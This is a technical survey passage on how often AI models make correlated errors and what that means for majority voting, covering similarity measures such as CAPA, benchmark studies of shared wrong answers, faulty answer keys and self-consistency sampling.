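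The latent correlation r and the error correlation ρ are easy to confuse because Turkmen and colleagues and Li and Hai both write the latent correlation as ρ. The floor formula uses r. For voters with p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the error correlation is 0.37, and using it in that formula by mistake gives a floor of 8.3% instead of 13.9%. The effective number of votes is calculated from ρ, which gives an upper limit of 2.7 for the same voters, whereas using r would give 1.67.

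*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its analysis mistakenly used ρ in place of r. Across 67 AI models answering competition mathematics problems, the average ρ was 0.53 and the average r was 0.78. The Gaussian model predicted that all 67 would fail together on 0.16% of the problems when r was set to 0.53, and on 2.1%, thirteen times as many, when it was set to 0.78.

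Estimates of r are unreliable when voters make few errors. Suppose two voters each get 4 of 200 questions wrong. If they share no errors, the method returns −1, the lowest possible value. One shared error gives about 0.63 and two give about 0.85, so a single question can determine whether the voters look like opposites or near-copies. Li and Hai had a similar problem with models that approved or rejected almost everything, and they excluded pairs that included those models from their summaries of r.

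Estimating r separately for each pair can also produce values that cannot all be true together. For example, three voters cannot all have a correlation of −1 with one another, because two voters who are both the opposite of the third must be alike. Chen's estimates for the 67 models did not form a valid set of correlations, so Chen replaced them with the nearest valid set, which lowered the average r from 0.78 to 0.74.

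### What the model assumes and where it can fail

The one-factor model assumes that a single shared factor accounts for all dependence between voters, that every pair has the same r, and that the hidden scores are normal. One can relax the second assumption by giving each pair its own correlation and each voter its own threshold. Li and Hai also estimate separate accuracies and correlations for cases that deserve approval and cases that deserve rejection, since voters may share one kind of mistake more than the other.

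Li and Hai tested how much these refinements matter, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on four tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truthfulness of answers. They fitted each version of the model to half of the cases and used it to predict the losses of panels of three to nine voters on the other half, where a loss is a weighted count of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the version that assumes independence scored 0.840, the one-factor model 0.906, and the version with a separate correlation for each pair 0.967. Letting the correlations differ between pairs improved the predictions almost as much as allowing for correlation at all.

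Turkmen and colleagues checked the normality assumption more directly, with twelve AI models answering yes-or-no versions of medical exam questions. They estimated r for each of the 66 pairs, simulated errors from the fitted statistical model, and counted how many AI models were wrong on the same question. The simulated counts closely matched the real ones. The match for pairs is automatic because they chose each r to produce it, but the match for larger groups is evidence for the statistical model. This evidence is somewhat weaker than Li and Hai's, because Turkmen and colleagues fitted and tested the statistical model on the same data.

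Despite both results, the model cannot recover the distribution of θ from pairs alone. Voters A and B answered the mixed set of easy and hard questions, on which a large panel is right 75% of the time. The Gaussian model with p = 0.7 and r = 0.31 reproduces A and B's joint record exactly but predicts 82.5% for the large panel.

Predictions of joint errors can be further off. The table adds a Gaussian panel with the same p of 0.70 and ρ of 0.40 as the copying and trick-question panels. In the Gaussian panel, this ρ corresponds to r ≈ 0.61.

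| | Accuracy of nine voters | Limit | All nine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying panel | 0.82 | 0.88 | 12.0% |
| Gaussian panel | 0.74 | 0.75 | 4.5% |
| Trick-question panel | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.4% |

A Gaussian model fitted to the copying panel would underestimate both how often the majority is right and how often every member is wrong. The copying panel has both the most accurate majority and the most frequent unanimous failures, so neither rate can be inferred from the other.

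The model underestimates unanimous failure because, whenever r is below 1, it keeps θ above zero on even the hardest questions. The predicted share of questions that everyone gets wrong therefore shrinks to zero as voters are added. In the copying panel, θ is exactly zero on 12% of questions, so that share never drops below 12%. Chen proves the general point with a model in which all voters fail together on a fixed share of questions and err independently on the rest. A Gaussian model fitted to pairs of such voters exactly matches how often two of them fail together, but the larger the panel, the more it underestimates how often all of them do. In Chen's data, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the predicted 2.1%.

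## How often different AI models make the same mistake

The calculations so far assumed a value for the correlation between voters. For AI models, researchers estimate it from benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so it also matters whether two models that are both wrong chose the same option. A wrong answer is less likely to win a plurality when the wrong votes are split among several options.

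### Four measures of similarity

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. It can be measured without an answer key, but it is high for any two accurate models. If two models are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, both are right on 81% of questions, so they agree on at least 81%.

Agreement when both are wrong is the share of questions missed by both models on which they choose the same wrong option. If a question has k options and the models pick at random among the wrong ones, they match with probability 1/(k−1), or one third for four options. This measure doesn't show how often the models fail together, since two models that both miss 3 questions can have the same rate as two that both miss 300.

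The error correlation, ρ, reflects how often models fail together but not which wrong answers they gave.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that takes both into account, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just the option it ranks first. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that two models assign to option o, their observed agreement is

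A = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), summed over the options.

This is the chance that an answer drawn at random from one model matches an answer drawn from the other. CAPA compares it with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

E = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂) × average over questions of 1/(k−1).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. The measure is then

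CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E).

It is 0 for models that agree as often as independent ones would, negative for models that agree less often, and at most 1.

If only the chosen answers are available, one can assign probability 1 to each chosen option. The table does this for voters A and B from the earlier example, now with four options per question. Each voter got 140 of 200 questions right, and both were wrong on the same 26.

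| | Raw agreement | Agreement when both are wrong | ρ | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, same wrong option on 18 of the 26 | 62% | 69% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| A and B, never the same wrong option | 53% | 0% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Two independent models with 90% accuracy | 81% | 33% | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, A is 124/200 = 0.62 and E is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, so CAPA is 0.10/0.48 = 0.21. The independent models have the highest raw agreement in the table. The first two rows have the same ρ, although the errors in the first would harm a vote more.

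CAPA also has weaknesses. Indecision lowers the score, so a model that assigns 50% to each answer on every yes-or-no question scores 0 when compared with an exact copy of itself. The formula for E also assumes that all questions are equally hard and all wrong options are equally attractive, so CAPA rises when most models get a question wrong or when most of them choose the same wrong option.

### How often models choose the same wrong option

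*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity between models on three datasets. The first covered 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The second covered 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions and came from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project.

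When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average in the Hugging Face data, where random choice would give 12.7%. In the HELM data the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of HELM pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. If one model in such a pair grades the other, it will mark many of their shared mistakes as correct, as Kim and colleagues also found.

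Some pairs of models nearly always chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Two Llama models from Meta, one built on a close relative of the other, did so on 97% of the questions they both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 shared errors on about 22% of all questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, although the companies had disclosed no direct relationship between the two models.

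For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, which made 1,800 combinations. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of these by hand, subtracted the human rating from each model's rating, and correlated the differences. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This correlation is harder to interpret than the multiple-choice results, because subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings gives them a shared error whenever the human rating is off. Even if the human and both models erred independently and by similar amounts, the correlation would be 0.5.

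An earlier comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), found much weaker agreement among 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 questions. For each pair of models, Bradley calculated how many standard deviations the number of matching wrong answers was above the number expected by chance. The lowest score was 2.97 and the median was 13.15, so chance is a poor explanation for the matches. But the score grows with the number of questions both models got wrong, which was about 4,600 for the median pair. With that many questions, a score of 13.15 means that the two models gave the same wrong answer to roughly 19% of them, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

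It is unclear why this is so far below the 42% that Kim and colleagues found. The many models in their data that shared a base model do not explain the gap, because even pairs with different developers and architectures matched about 40% of the time.

On 160 of the questions, all 37 of Bradley's models were wrong. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100% across those questions.

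Newer models also share many of their errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models in pairs on questions about images. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% on questions about Colombian law. For 15 leading models, Chen reports an average ρ of 0.46 on one benchmark and 0.38 on another. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the 15 models count as about 2.0 independent voters on the first benchmark and 2.4 on the second.

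Numerical answers show a similar pattern. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and measured errors in powers of ten. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed this trend and limited the influence of extreme values, two models' average errors on a question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

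### Shared companies, shared architectures and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used regressions to see which characteristics of a pair of models are associated with agreement when both are wrong. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement rate and sharing an architecture added 7.6, with the other characteristics held fixed. Models of similar size also agreed more. In the HELM data, where architecture and size were often unknown, sharing a company added 2.2 points. In the résumé ratings, the effect of sharing a company was not clearly different from zero. Fortuna and Bertalanič also did not detect higher correlation between models of the same family.

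Accuracy mattered in all three datasets, but the regressions include an interaction between the two models' accuracies, which makes the coefficients hard to read one at a time. The table combines them for models from different companies. (For the résumé ratings, "accuracy" is a model's correlation with the human ratings, and the entries are correlations rather than agreement rates.)

| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
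|---|---|---|---|
| Both average | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Both one standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Both one standard deviation below average | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| One above, one below | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

In the HELM data, agreement rises steadily with accuracy. In the other two datasets, two weak models are about as similar as two average ones, and only pairs of strong models are clearly more similar. The Hugging Face result changed when Kim and colleagues repeated the regression using the number of questions that at least one of the two models missed as the denominator. Two weak models were then just as similar as two strong ones, and both kinds of pair were more similar than a strong model paired with a weak one.

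Goel and colleagues found a clearer trend when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher CAPA on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The 130 models come from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two results are only partly independent.

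Accurate models may make similar mistakes because they miss only the hard questions, and hard questions make all models look alike. Goel and colleagues tested this explanation and found that CAPA, their measure of how much models' mistakes overlap, was only slightly higher on harder questions.

Evidence from 2026 mostly points the same way, but it rests on few models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models acting as judges, each choosing the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a test for such judges, the average ρ was 0.42 between frontier models (the most capable ones) from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between frontier models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On a second dataset, the frontier judges lost most of their accuracy advantage over the others, but their errors were about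 as correlated, with six judges amounting to 1.96 effective votes, compared with 1.88 on RewardBench. Higher accuracy on the task therefore does not seem to explain the correlation.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement beyond chance was 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. Agreement also rose with size, from 0.041 for two small models to 0.164 for two frontier models. The sample cannot separate the effect of year from that of size, because three of the 2026 models and none of the 2024 models were frontier models. These figures include agreement on good answers as well as shared mistakes. The models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so some of the increase may come from better answers.

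*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite pattern on 62 tasks. The error scores of eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. Those of the two best models, a Claude model and a Gemini model, had a correlation of 0.12, though this figure comes from only one pair of strong models.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make models appear to share mistakes, and this alone can make more accurate models look more alike. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the key is wrong on 30 of them. Two models both give the true answer to those 30, so they are marked as making 30 identical mistakes. On the other 970, they make errors independently and choose among the wrong options at random.

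| Accuracy on the other 970 questions | Agreement when both are wrong | ρ | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 84% | 0.21 | 0.22 |

All three measures rise with accuracy, even though the models share no more real mistakes than expected by chance. The two models in the more accurate pair both miss only about 10 of the 970 questions, so the 30 faulty questions account for most of their recorded shared errors. Goel and colleagues' check for difficulty does not rule this out, because a question with a wrong answer key can be easy.

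Errors in the answer key are most common on questions where the models agree most. Bradley looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. He considers these cases exceptional and says the key is usually right.

Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical model of question difficulty and AI model ability to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong answer key or no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others. Developers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy their mistakes, so shared errors on two benchmarks may not be independent confirmation.

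Even if every model disagrees with the answer key, that does not prove the key is wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, all usable model answers agreed on an option other than the key's for 8.9% of the questions. The paper calls these questions only candidates for relabelling, because the models' errors are correlated. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) takes the same view when seven runs agree on an answer that differs from the key. Its manual check of three suspicious questions found one with evidence of a wrong key, one that was ambiguous and one that listed the same wrong option twice.

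It can also be hard to say what counts as a mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions on which four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format. On a third question, the models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. On a fourth, they identified the right compound but left out details of its three-dimensional structure that the key required.

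How much wrong answer keys matter depends on the benchmark. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their estimation questions as possibly having a wrong answer key. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so wrong keys were not the main source of the shared error in that set.

### Hard questions and tempting options

A hard question or a tempting wrong option can also lead models to the same error. The vote is then actually wrong, whereas a mistake in the answer key causes a correct vote to be marked wrong. Such shared errors are not evidence that the models reason alike, since people fall for tempting options too. In *DialToM* (2026), three people answered each of 900 questions about conversations, and those who were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option, which the test's designers had written to resemble the correct one.

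A correlation between models' results can be interpreted in different ways. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the right-or-wrong records of four models had pairwise correlations of 0.40 to 0.52. The paper interprets this as a sign that some questions are harder than others, and roughly measures a question's difficulty by the share of other models that answered it correctly.

Models sometimes favor certain answer options even without seeing the question. When Bradley gave GPT-4o only the options from nine multiple-choice problems and asked it to choose, it still had strong preferences. In at least one case, it kept choosing the same wrong answer it had chosen when it saw the question.

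Some apparent convergence is due to chance. *ADAGE* (2026) tested 14 models on analogies between proverbs, with three wrong options per question. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, more than half of the wrong answers to a question fell on the most popular wrong option. The paper compares this with the one third expected from an even split, but if ten models choose at random among three options, the most popular one gets 49% of the choices on average. A figure slightly above one half would therefore be very weak evidence that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

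Models may also favour the same answer letter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, but this result depended on one very small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, using a baseline that preserved each model's letter preferences. GPT-4.1 still matched the wrong answers of two of the Claude models significantly more often than expected. The result for the third was not significant, but it was based on only 12 shared errors.

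Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected directly for wrong options that tempt many models. They had 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They used the other 36 models as a baseline, so a match counted for less if those models' wrong answers to the question clustered on one option.

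After this correction, the average excess over chance was about 0.14 (the maximum is 1), so tempting options did not account for all the shared errors. But the baseline assumes that whether one model errs is independent of whether the other does, so if some questions are harder for every model, the joint errors they cause still count as excess. On the benchmarks where both measures apply, this measure and CAPA ranked pairs of models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98.

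Tieman and Markou also tested whether the models' ordinary writing predicts which pairs fail together. Similarity in the order of characters, which they estimated with a text-compression program, was predictive, and the excess fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning was not predictive, since the excess was 0.141 for the pairs whose texts were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart.

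## Voting over repeated answers from one model

Asking one model the same question several times is the easiest way to set up a vote, since it needs no second model. But the voters are very similar because all the samples come from the same parameters. They share the model's systematic errors and differ only by chance.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for questions with a definite final answer. It has three steps:

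1. A developer writes a prompt with a few worked examples, so that the model reasons step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting).
2. The model answers the question many times. It picks each next word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the reasoning and the final answer can change from one attempt to the next.
3. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most frequent answer.

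A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues compared a single greedy answer with a vote over 40 samples. The table gives their results for PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Type of answer | Greedy answer | Vote of 40 |
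|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | number | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | yes or no | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | multiple choice | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | multiple choice | 79.0% | 80.7% |

The 17.9-point gain on GSM8K is measured from a greedy answer rather than a random sample, so it is not exactly the gain from one vote to forty. Voting also helped much weaker models. LaMDA-137B went from 17.1% to 27.7% on GSM8K, although Condorcet's formula with p = 0.17 predicts a fall to almost zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct lines of reasoning all end at the same number, while mistakes tend to end at different ones. Weighting each vote by the probability PaLM-540B assigned to the whole attempt, adjusted for length, did not help (74.1%, against 74.4% for the unweighted vote).

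The third step works only if the program recognizes equivalent answers, such as "0.5" and "1/2". In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) compared two ways of reading a small mathematics model's answers. Voting accuracy was 54.9% with a mathematical checker. It fell to 37.4% with a simpler rule that read only the last boxed expression and found no usable answer in 36.5% of the samples.

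### Why the vote converges on the modal answer

Samples drawn separately at the same settings are independent given the question. Bay and Yearick checked this with a small Llama model and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using five sessions of 256 samples per problem. A problem's success rate hardly changed from session to session, and the correlation between samples on the same problem was about 0.0007. Across all problems, the error correlation was 0.40, because some problems were much harder than others.

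As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. The vote therefore converges on the model's most likely answer, and accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions for which that answer is correct.

With two possible answers, these are the questions where θ is above one half. With more than two, the correct answer can win with a much lower θ. Suppose θ is 0.35, so the model gives the correct answer 35% of the time. If the other 65% is spread over thirteen wrong answers at 5% each, the correct answer wins a vote over many samples. If one wrong answer instead gets 40% and the remaining 25% is scattered, that wrong answer wins.

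Gui and colleagues calculate how much the accuracy of a small vote can depend on whether the wrong answers agree. They draw nine answers at random from a pool of 20, of which eight are correct. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the twelve wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. Both cases look the same in a record that marks each sample only as right or wrong.

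Scattered errors are common in practice. Gui and colleagues compared a plurality vote with a stricter rule that counts a question as solved only if at least five of nine votes are correct. Across 104 combinations of model and task, plurality accuracy was higher by a median of 5.8 percentage points. In Bay and Yearick's MATH-500 data, θ was above one half on only 20% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on 45%.

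Voting takes more samples to find the modal answer when its lead over the runner-up is smaller. If the model chooses between two answers with probabilities 60% and 40%, nine votes select the modal answer 73% of the time and 101 votes select it 98% of the time. Most questions are less close, so the gains from voting usually come early. Accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off by about 64 samples. On SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions with up to ten options, Gui and colleagues found that going from 9 to 17 votes added only 0.19 to 0.56 points.

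### More samples, lower accuracy

Suppose each question in a benchmark has two possible answers, and θ is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.4 for the other half.

| | 1 sample | 3 samples | 9 samples | 101 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, questions with θ = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Vote, questions with θ = 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.267 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Vote, whole benchmark | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.633 | 0.511 | 0.5 |
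| Coverage, whole benchmark | 0.650 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1 |

A vote over three samples is slightly more accurate than a single sample, because the gain on the easier questions (7.2 points) exceeds the loss on the harder ones (4.8 points). With more samples, accuracy on the easier questions can barely rise further, while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling. A large vote is therefore much less accurate than a single sample, even though the average sample is right 65% of the time.

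Coverage, the share of questions on which at least one sample is correct, rises as more samples are drawn. If each sample is independently correct with probability θ, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct is 1 − (1−θ)ⁿ, which tends to 1 as n grows whenever θ is above zero. On a question with θ = 0.1, thirty samples include a correct answer 96% of the time, but a vote over many samples will not select it if the model gives some wrong answer more often.

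Bay and Yearick measured this gap in sampling records that other researchers had released.

| Model and benchmark | Samples per question | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

On 43% of the MATH-500 problems, the correct answer was among the samples but the vote did not select it. Turning coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, into accuracy requires a way to recognize correct answers, such as a test suite for code or a program that checks proofs. Without one, coverage can also overstate a model's ability, because ten random guesses at a four-option question include the correct answer 94% of the time.

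The error correlation for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K was 0.47, so 10,000 sampled answers to a question are equivalent to about two independent votes. Voting still raised accuracy by ten points, so here too the effective number of votes is a poor guide to how much voting improves accuracy.

### Hard science questions

On a real benchmark, voting can lower accuracy on more questions than it raises. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The samples came from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models that were not trained to reason at length. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 samples with that of one sample.

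| | Questions on which voting lowers accuracy | Average accuracy, one sample | Average accuracy, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 0.342 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 0.273 | 0.313 |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. When the most common answer is wrong, voting can lower accuracy by at most θ, the chance that a single answer is correct, which may be only 10 or 20 points. When the correct answer leads with 35%, voting can raise accuracy by 65 points. Qwen's largest loss was 47 points and its largest gain was 66.

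The percentages in the first column are less alarming than they seem, because a high rate of harm is almost unavoidable on a benchmark this hard for the model. Qwen's vote was right on about 37% of the questions, so its most common answer was wrong on about 63%. On those questions, voting lowers accuracy unless the model never gives the correct answer. Llama-3-8B was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

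The average gain is also less certain than the table suggests. Bahuguna used 47 questions to form hypotheses and set thresholds, then tested the hypotheses on the other 151. The prediction that voting would hurt on at least a third of the questions held for both models. But Qwen's average accuracy on those 151 questions was 0.318 with or without voting, so its whole gain came from the first 47.

### Why some models gain and others do not

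In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) sampled 13 open models up to 30 times per question on five benchmarks. The error correlation between samples ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. At the mean correlation, 30 samples count as about 1.3 independent votes. The correlation was high because each model got most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

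Voting improved accuracy very little. On GSM8K, where PaLM-540B had gained 17.9 points, going from 2 to 30 votes added an average of 0.3 points. Coverage rose from 34.3% with one sample to 54.4% with thirty, so more samples did produce more correct answers, but rarely often enough to win the vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič predicted the accuracy of different numbers of votes by drawing independent samples from each model's recorded answers, and their predictions were off by only 0.48 points on average.

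The prompt explains at least part of the difference from PaLM-540B. Wang and colleagues had the model reason before answering, whereas Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for the answer first and then a brief explanation. Two of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models, gpt-oss-20b and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, reasoned first anyway. Samples from these two had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the other eleven models. Going from 1 to 30 votes raised these two models' scores by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the others changed by at most 1.0 point in either direction.

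This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation. A model that works through a problem can make a mistake in one attempt and not in the next, and different mistakes produce different wrong numbers, while a model that answers immediately tends to repeat the same answer. But the comparison includes only two reasoning models, which were also the two most accurate.

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers vary more but doesn't necessarily make the vote more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation fell and coverage rose, but the accuracy of the vote stayed the same. The extra variety was mostly additional wrong answers.

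For questions with two possible answers, there is a limit on how much voting can change accuracy. If θ is above one half, an unlimited vote raises accuracy from θ to 1, a gain of 1−θ. If θ is below one half, the vote lowers accuracy from θ to 0, a loss of θ. Either way, the change is the smaller of θ and 1−θ, which is never more than 2θ(1−θ). Since the variance of θ is ρp(1−p), the average of 2θ(1−θ) over all questions is

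2p(1−p)(1−ρ).

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.95, voting can raise or lower accuracy on the benchmark by at most 1.6 percentage points. Resampling therefore gains almost nothing for a model that screens items with a yes or a no and gives nearly the same verdict each time. Voting can still help on yes-or-no questions. When PaLM-540B reasoned before answering on StrategyQA, the vote was 6.3 points more accurate than its greedy answer.

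With more than two possible answers, the limit of 2θ(1−θ) may not hold. If the correct answer is the most common one at 35%, voting over enough samples can raise accuracy from 35% toward 100%. That is a gain of up to 65 points, while 2θ(1−θ) is only 45.5 points. Voting can therefore help more on arithmetic questions than on yes-or-no questions with the same θ, because the wrong votes can be divided among several numbers.

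Averaging numerical estimates from one model is limited in a similar way. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked ten of the models 529 questions that require a rough numerical estimate, and measured errors in powers of ten. On average, 87% of a model's squared error came from its typical error on each question, which all its samples share. Averaging can remove only the remaining 13%. For nine of the ten models, combining five estimates reduced the mean absolute error by 0.9% to 8.1%. For the tenth, whose estimates varied most, the reduction was 15.4%.

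### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning also affects which wrong answers a model gives. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples, eight for each of 1,171 questions from each of eight model configurations. Half of the samples came from two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, run with reasoning on and off. Each model used the same parameters and sampling settings in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the results.

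For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers were identical. This probability was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks). For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. Several of the differences are too uncertain to mean much individually, so the evidence is the consistent increase across all ten.

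A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, and the questions it still gets wrong may just have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. Wrong answers were again more alike with reasoning on in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few such questions.

If wrong answers coincide more often, they are harder to outvote, so voting should help less. But reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which the distribution of wrong answers matters. With reasoning, the share of questions with fewer than half of the eight samples correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about 25% of a single sample's errors, both for the four configurations with reasoning and for the four without.

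These results are hard to reconcile with the larger gains that Fortuna and Bertalanič found for reasoning models. The experiments used different models, prompts and temperatures, and the answer-first prompt may have made the models without reasoning give the same answer unusually often. Whether reasoning makes voting more useful probably depends on how a model answers without reasoning.

### What agreement says about correctness

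If 58 of 64 samples give the same answer, the model would very probably give it again. The chance that it is correct depends on how often the model gives wrong answers just as consistently. In a large vote on the earlier benchmark, where θ is 0.9 or 0.4, 90% agreement always means a correct answer and 60% always means a wrong one. If the harder questions had θ = 0.1, every question would show 90% agreement and half of the answers would be wrong. Drawing more samples would measure agreement more precisely but would not help distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones.

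Real models are somewhere between these cases. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, report that a randomly chosen correct vote has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 61% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. If agreement carried no information about correctness, the figure would be 50%.

On hard questions, the majority answer can often be wrong even when most of a model's samples agree. When Bahuguna grouped the GPQA Diamond questions by agreement, Qwen's vote was right on only 52.5% of the questions in the highest-agreement group. Llama's was right on 28.6%, less often than in its lowest-agreement group. According to Althoubi, Ding (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions on which more than 80% of its samples agreed. Some of that agreement came from the order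 of the answer options, since shuffling them reduced the vote's accuracy from 50% to 29%. The 48% figure is uncertain because members of a graduate course collected the data in separate runs and did not log which version of the model they used.

Zhang and colleagues used the same data to study why samples agree on wrong answers. One possible cause is a stable preference for a particular wrong answer to a question, which independent samples would repeatedly produce. To test this, for each run of 50 samples, they estimated from the other runs how often GPT-4.1 gave each answer to the same question, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities. In runs where the vote was wrong, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the observed agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers.

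The remaining agreement could mean that samples in the same run are not fully independent, but it could also come from differences between runs. If some course members used another temperature or model version, samples within a run would be more alike than the pooled preferences predict. When Zhang and colleagues allowed preferences to vary between runs, that variation more than accounted for the remaining agreement. They also sampled five open models under one fixed procedure, and stable preferences reproduced practically all of the agreement in those samples. They cannot say whether GPT-4.1 differs because of the model or because of how its data were collected.

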